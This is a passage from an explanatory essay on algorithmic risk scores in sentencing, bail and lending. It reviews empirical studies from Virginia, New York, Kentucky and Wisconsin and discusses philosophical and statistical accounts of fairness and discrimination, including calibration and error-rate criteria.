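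The score is also a weak predictor. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score 58% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest that used more information, including race, and it ranked such pairs correctly only 59% of the time. They conclude that Virginia's checklist is sound. It may be about as good as the records allow, but the records are evidently of little use for predicting who will reoffend within this fairly similar group of people.

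### How judges departed from the recommendations

According to the draft, judges diverted 44% of the defendants with a tick and 16% of those without one. They would have diverted some of the first group anyway, so the 44% figure overstates the score's influence.

The judges' departures varied with defendants' age, sex, employment and race. The appendix compares defendants with the same score, guideline recommendation and judge. Those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were 12% shorter than men's, unemployed defendants' were 7% shorter than employed defendants', and Black defendants' were 13% longer than other defendants'.

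Stevenson and Doleac see the shorter sentences for young people as deliberate leniency. Courts have long treated the young as less blameworthy, whereas youth raises the risk score and so counts in favor of prison. Another possible explanation is that a 20-year-old usually has a lighter record than a 45-year-old with the same score, because many of the younger person's points are for age. A judge who looked only at records would therefore be more lenient with the 20-year-old. This probably doesn't fully explain the shorter sentences, because the comparison adjusts for the guideline recommendation, which partly reflects the defendant's record. Under either explanation, judges punished people less for being young than the score implied they should.

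The score still hurt young defendants. After Virginia adopted it, people under 23 became about four percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences rose by about 12%, both relative to older defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities. In a summary of the accepted article, Stevenson (2024) suggests that this was because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly without the score. In an earlier draft, Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out a moderate increase in the gap. They also found that in the courts where the score seemed most influential, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' sentences. They called this result a red flag rather than a basis for general conclusions, and it does not appear in the published abstract or appendix.

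The score's influence soon faded. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was indistinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. One judge dismissed the score, telling interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics". In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered it.

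Judges may ignore a recommendation because they are sceptical of the score, or because there is no local treatment programme to send the person to. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about the score, found that its use depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes.

### What strict adherence would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The table uses two versions of the simulation from their appendix. One spares everyone with a low-risk rating from jail and prison. The other gives them a year in jail if the guidelines recommended prison. The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of people going to jail or prison, with brackets around changes that could be zero.

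| | What judges did | No jail or prison for low-risk people | A year in jail if the guidelines recommended prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | (+1) | −19 | −7 |
| Under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 | +12 | +8 |
| Black relative to other defendants | (−1) | (+3) | (0) |

If judges had followed the score strictly, far fewer people would have been behind bars, as the legislature wanted. The published abstract lists longer sentences for young people as a drawback. In the version with no jail or prison, though, young defendants would have been worse off only relative to older ones. The share of young defendants sent to jail would have fallen by roughly 10 percentage points, while the share of older defendants would have fallen by more than twice as much.

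The draft had emphasised these disparities, estimating that full compliance would raise Black defendants' chance of incarceration by almost four percentage points relative to white defendants. In the appendix, the estimates range from a fall of two points to a rise of three, depending on how the simulation treats each group, and none is statistically significant.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that reoffending would have been slightly higher if judges had strictly followed the score. In the simulation behind this estimate, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The selective-labels problem applies here too. If judges imprisoned people partly because of real dangers that the score missed, the increase would be larger than estimated.

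### The New York simulation

A simulation of bail decisions in New York City had suggested much larger gains. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues fitted a model made of many decision trees to past cases, then estimated what would happen if it decided whom to jail before trial. Crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, could fall by up to 24.7% with no increase in the jail population, or the jail population could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

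Gains this large are possible only if judges make serious mistakes, and the New York data suggest they do. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the selective-labels problem more thoroughly than most researchers. New York assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people whom only lenient judges would release to estimate how some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

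The simulation may still overstate what a court would gain. It replaced the judge with the model, but real judges can reject a recommendation, as Virginia's judges did more than half the time. Some apparent mistakes may also be deliberate. The simulation counts releasing a high-risk 19-year-old as an error, but the judge may have known the risk and thought jail too harsh for someone so young. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies therefore exaggerated how badly judges predict.

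Kleinberg and colleagues have a fairly good answer. New York law required bail judges to consider only risk, while sentencing judges must also consider blame and deterrence, so Virginia's results do not refute the New York study. But bail judges may be reluctant to jail teenagers despite the legal rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a later analysis of the same New York data by Ashesh Rambachan supports a middle position. It found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions with a model's where they made these mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether a model should replace every decision depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

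### Recommendations as cover for judges

Simulations also leave out the consequences for judges. A judge may face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime, but few people notice when a judge jails someone who would not have reoffended. A judge can cite a low risk score to defend a lenient sentence.

Virginia uses a separate score for sex offenders, which can only raise the upper end of the recommended sentencing range, by up to 300%. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that after the score was introduced, sentences for sexual assault rose sharply but sentences for rape fell. The 2019 draft, which covered both scores, put the fall for rape at about 24%. Judges may have felt safer giving a shorter sentence when the score had not raised the range.

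Kentucky provides a cleaner test because the state added a recommendation without giving judges new information about defendants. Its bail judges were already receiving risk scores in June 2011, when the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone below the high-risk range. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024) found that decisions not to require money bail then rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases, or about 50% for those near the cutoff. This fits the idea that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge personally.

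White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can create a statewide racial gap even if each judge treats both races alike, just as pooling two employers' hiring records can create a gap that doesn't exist at either employer.

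Election pressure can also make judges follow harsh recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. The judges soon returned to their usual practice, and the rate at which defendants broke the conditions of release changed little.

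### A randomised trial and the wider evidence

The strongest evidence on whether scores improve judges' decisions comes from a randomised trial in Wisconsin of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-item pretrial score that US courts use. In each of 1,891 cases, the trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the score and its recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first such trial in real courts.

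Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of judges without them. The rates of needless severity and mistaken leniency did not differ significantly between the two groups, and this held across sex and race. The trial could have missed a modest effect, because with about 950 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs in 30% of them, chance alone can produce a difference of four percentage points. Following the score in every case would probably have made decisions worse, since it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended.

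Studies without random assignment are slightly more favourable to risk scores. A 2019 review of 22 such studies found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted the scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that scores affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but reported that few of the studies were good. Its finding is therefore only weakly reassuring, especially since Kentucky shows that differences between judges can produce a gap between groups.

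Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, unlike the participants who copied biased hiring recommendations in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Judges have more information about each case and more experience making the decision than those participants had.

In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, some judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and others did worse. Those who outperformed it were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict whether someone would break the conditions of release.

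## When a statistical disadvantage is wrong

Virginia's judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than older ones with the same risk score, although youth predicts reoffending. If they were lenient on purpose, they thought a trait can predict reoffending well and still be a bad reason to send someone to prison. Virginia allowed both the score and the leniency, so the law does not settle whether they were right. Moral philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes it wrong to disadvantage someone because of a predictive trait, and some cases are wrong under one account but not under another.

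### Harm, insult and lower standing

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong when it leaves people worse off, and that the harm counts for more if they were already badly off through no fault of their own. Austria's formula took points off a jobseeker for being a woman. On this view, she has a complaint if the lower score would have reduced the help she got, but not if it would have increased it.

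The lender in the opening example, which approves group A twice as often as group B, is harder to judge. Lowering its threshold would give loans to 600 more people in B, of whom 480 would repay and 120 would default. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that borrowers who default and face foreclosure may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. Whether the lender's threshold is wrong therefore depends on how bad a default is compared with a refusal, which approval rates don't measure.

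The harm account does not easily explain what was wrong with Amazon's tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". If recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, as Amazon said, no woman lost a job because of it, and on this view nothing wrong happened. Eidelson adds that concern for the worst off cannot explain why discrimination law singles out race and sex, since the same concern applies equally to a rule that hurts people who had poor parents. An employer might do more for the worst off by keeping an efficient test and giving away the savings, because the poorest people are seldom borderline candidates for its jobs.

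Deborah Hellman, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2008 that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as having lower moral worth. In her view, whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in a particular society, regardless of the person's intent or whether further harm follows. Treating the word "women's" as a flaw in a programmer's résumé is a plausible example, even if no recruiter reads the scores. But nobody at Amazon chose that rule, and it is unclear what a rule means when nobody knows it exists. The meaning would be much clearer if an employer discovered the rule and kept it.

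In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) accepts that explicit classification by race or sex demeans people more often than a neutral rule does. Demeaning is therefore a weak ground for objecting to a lender that looks only at credit histories. It is unclear whether the Austrian formula demeaned women, because it openly subtracted points for being a woman, but its defenders presented it as a way to expose discrimination by employers.

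Sophia Moreau, a Canadian philosopher of law, holds that discrimination fails to treat people as equals. It can do this by keeping a group in a subordinate position, denying people basic goods such as clean water, or taking away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom. This is the freedom to make choices without constantly having to consider how one's race or sex will be a disadvantage. A woman who knew about Amazon's tool would have lost some of this freedom, because she would have had to decide whether to leave the women's chess club off her résumé. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau argues that indirect discrimination can take away this freedom too.

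But people have to take account of their traits in many harmless ways. A 20-year-old who hires a car may expect to pay extra, and few would call this a serious wrong. Moreau holds that people have a right to deliberative freedom only in some circumstances, so the account needs a way to identify those circumstances. Subordination could be the test, which would explain why unequal mortgage approvals for Black and white Americans seem worse than higher car-hire prices for the young. But it would also make the points Virginia adds for youth hard to criticise, even though they could help send someone to prison.

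### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman also argues that applying a neutral rule can be wrong because people have a moral reason not to compound an injustice, even one that somebody else committed. Someone compounds an injustice by using it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to treat the victim worse, which adds to the harm. One example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The price is accurate, since abuse victims are more likely to die during the policy, but it adds a financial cost to the harm she has already suffered. An insurer that ignored this risk might lose customers to competitors that did not, so the remedy may have to be a law. Hellman cites a count of 42 US states that have banned at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

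Other reasons can outweigh this moral one. An employer may have to reject someone whose underfunded school left her without the skills for the job. Hellman allows that the principle might help only candidates who fall just short of the usual standard.

Whether the lender's refusal is wrong depends on why people in B have short credit histories. Refusing them compounds an injustice if banks used to turn them away, but may not if they recently moved to the country, even though their files and their chances of repaying are the same in both cases. A lender usually cannot tell which explanation is right, but Hellman thinks a good reason to suspect injustice is enough.

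The principle does not cover Virginia's points for youth, because being young is not the result of an earlier injustice. It also fails to cover some familiar cases of sex discrimination. Minimum height requirements for prison guards exclude many women, and the US Supreme Court has recognised a disparate-impact claim against them, but no earlier injustice explains why women are shorter than men.

Eidelson proposes looking at future effects instead. When a society's worse-off people come disproportionately from one visible group, that pattern causes further harm. Employers start judging skill by race, people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire the skill, and the stereotype comes true. Segregation makes this worse, because people whose friends and relatives are also poor have fewer contacts who can help them find work. Accurate selection sustains this pattern, so Eidelson would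 object to it even if an employer knew for certain who would do the job best.

Real predictions tend to make the result even more unequal, because people from a disadvantaged group who would succeed often look less promising than others who would succeed. In the lender's case, B makes up 48% of the applicants who would repay but only 33% of those who get loans.

Eidelson's account explains why the lender's gap is troubling, if approving more people in B would weaken the pattern rather than leave many of them in foreclosure. But it makes the refused applicant's own complaint secondary. On this view, discrimination law gives such people rights because helping them changes the pattern, not because they have been wronged more than other people who get no help.

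### Judging people by what others have done

The Finnish man who could not buy building materials on credit had a reasonable complaint. Svea seems to have wronged him by judging him on how other men and other Finnish speakers had paid their bills, without asking about his own income. The accounts so far do not explain his complaint well, because the harm was modest, men and Finnish speakers are not subordinate groups in Finland, and no known injustice led to his low score.

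People often express this complaint as a demand to be treated as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubted that this demand makes sense, because evidence about an individual also relies on generalisations. A lender can treat a missed payment as evidence about an applicant only because other people who missed payments later defaulted.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a probability can come from one individual or from many. Someone can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times or by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. Likewise, a car insurer can set a driver's price from that driver's own record or from the records of other drivers of the same age and sex. They argue that using other people's records treats the driver as an example of a type, which is wrong unless other considerations justify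 it.

This distinction does not help much with the cases. No court can release the same defendant a thousand times to see how often he reoffends, so nearly every score used in courts and banks relies on other people's records, including ordinary scores based on income and payment history. If an ordinary score and Svea's share this fault, it can't explain why Svea's seems so much worse.

A better reply depends on which traits a score uses and whether the person could have controlled them. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, partly by paying attention to the choices through which they have shaped their lives, and that this is compatible with generalising about them. Payment history reflects some of those choices, but a person's mother tongue does not. In Virginia, a young man's age could count for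 more than an older man's record. Amazon's tool had a different fault, since it penalised a woman for something she had chosen to do.

Whether people can control a trait cannot be the only test of whether it is wrong to use it. People can choose their religion, but a lender still should not use it. A doctor has to consider a patient's age to treat them well, even though no one chooses their age. Viganò and colleagues cite the view that an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so makes the patient more likely to survive. Lack of control seems to matter most when a decision blames or punishes someone. Youth would then be a bad reason for a longer sentence but could be a good reason to offer someone training.

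Lippert-Rasmussen instead interprets the demand as a duty to use all the relevant information one can reasonably get. Under this duty, the lender would have to collect rent records, which would help many good payers in B. But Svea would also have to keep using sex alongside income if sex improved the predictions.

### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

Many computer scientists have tried to define fairness by a statistic, such as equal error rates. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) tests eleven such criteria on an imaginary case.

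Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. Each coin is biased and has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. A program reads each label, reports that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The program makes mistakes because the tosses are random, but no other program could be expected to do as well. It also ignores the rooms, and Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

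Suppose room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance. Room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels predict, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
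| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Calibration is the only one of Hedden's eleven criteria that holds, and it must hold here because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads. The measures that both sides used in the COMPAS dispute fail, including the positive predictive value that Northpointe relied on. The program makes fewer mistakes in room A because the coins there are strongly biased, while those in room B have close to a 50% chance of heads and are harder to predict. Unequal base rates are not the cause, since half the people in each room get heads.

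Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria are not necessary for fairness, because one fair case that violates them is enough to show this. Violating one may still be evidence that a program relies on something it should not, and people can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. Hedden also does not think that calibration guarantees fairness. The lender's score in the opening example is calibrated, and it would stay calibrated if the lender refused to look at rent records to keep B out.

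### Whether the coins are a good guide to people

Viganò and colleagues object that each coin has its own known probability, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's probability from data on other defendants. A criterion that is unnecessary for coins could therefore be necessary for people. If judging someone by other people's records needs a justification, part of it might be that the mistakes are distributed fairly across groups. Their logic is sound, but Viganò and colleagues do not establish that fairness requires equal error rates or any other particular criterion.

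Hedden partly anticipates this objection by also imagining an ordinary score for reoffending or default that gives each person's true probability, with people again assigned to the two rooms at random. The criteria can still fail, even though nobody does worse because of their room. But that failure depends on chance giving the rooms very different mixtures of people, which can easily happen with 20 people in each room, whereas with 20,000 the rooms would be almost identical. The gap in error rates in Broward County involved thousands of defendants, so it needs an explanation other than chance, and the coin example leaves out anything that could provide one.

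Some philosophers have looked at how real groups come to differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Grant that disadvantaged people who would repay a loan have trouble showing it, because they share traits, such as living in a poor neighbourhood, with people who would not. Lazar and Stone argue that a model that predicts less well for a disadvantaged group is unfair when its makers could improve those predictions without making predictions for everyone else unreasonably worse.

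The best reply to Hedden's coin example seems to be that a lender can often learn more about someone with a thin credit file, whereas nobody could learn more about a coin's chances than what is written on its label. On this view, unequal errors are a fault when the lender could reasonably have reduced them, but fairness does not require equal errors everywhere.

Other critics question calibration, the one criterion that survived. Its defenders say that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, whatever their group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, eight groups of equal size all have a score of 8, and these are the shares who have the predicted outcome:

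| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the share is 80% for each race and each age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the share is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her score means 80% if a judge thinks of her as a white person, 67.5% if as a woman, and 70% if as a white woman aged 20. Calibrating the score by sex would help, but the score might still be wrong for people with a disability or some other trait. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor we could define a group as the people it gets wrong.

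Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration fixes what a score means for an individual, but calibration by race can still be useful. If a score of 8 meant a 90% risk for one race and 60% for another, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat defendants differently by race. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes this point and measures the degree of miscalibration by averaging the difference in outcomes between two groups at each score, giving more weight to scores that are common in both groups. The gap of up to 6.5 points among low-scoring defendants in Broward would count toward this average, but it would not by itself make COMPAS unfair.

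Miscalibration may not always be unfair either. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that it depends on the context. Lippert-Rasmussen observes in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Suppose 80% of local candidates with top interview marks succeed in the job, compared with 70% of foreign candidates with the same marks. The gap may arise only because the interviewers know less about foreign qualifications.

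### Three different complaints

People disagree partly because they use the word "discrimination" for different complaints. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas found this in early public debate about data mining. Some critics feared hidden prejudice, others feared errors, and others objected to accurate predictions that perpetuated inequality.

Better data can resolve a complaint that a prediction is inaccurate. The lender that misrecorded B's payments could correct its files, and a court could stop treating arrests as a reliable count of crimes.

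Better data would not lower the abused woman's life insurance premium, because her risk really is higher. She objects that the prediction, though accurate, reflects past injustice. Hellman suggests looking for predictors that past injustice has affected less, and warns that a program will find them only if someone directs it to. Hedden suggests leaving the prediction alone and instead, for example, paying reparations or setting different thresholds for different groups, though US law often forbids the latter.

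A third complaint is that the decision should not rest on a prediction at all. Several legal scholars argue that a court should not convict someone on the grounds that most people like him are guilty. Many people think a sentence should likewise depend on what the defendant did. Replacing the program with a human would not answer this complaint if the human relied on the same prediction.

Virginia's sentencing score, for example, added points for youth. Young offenders probably did reoffend more often, and their youth did not result from any injustice. If a sentence should depend only on the crime, a more accurate score would not be any better. But Virginia also needed some way to choose whom to keep out of prison. One can consistently accept a prediction as a reason to spare someone a sentence he deserves and reject it as a reason to give someone else a longer one. Virginia's score seems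 to have been used for both.
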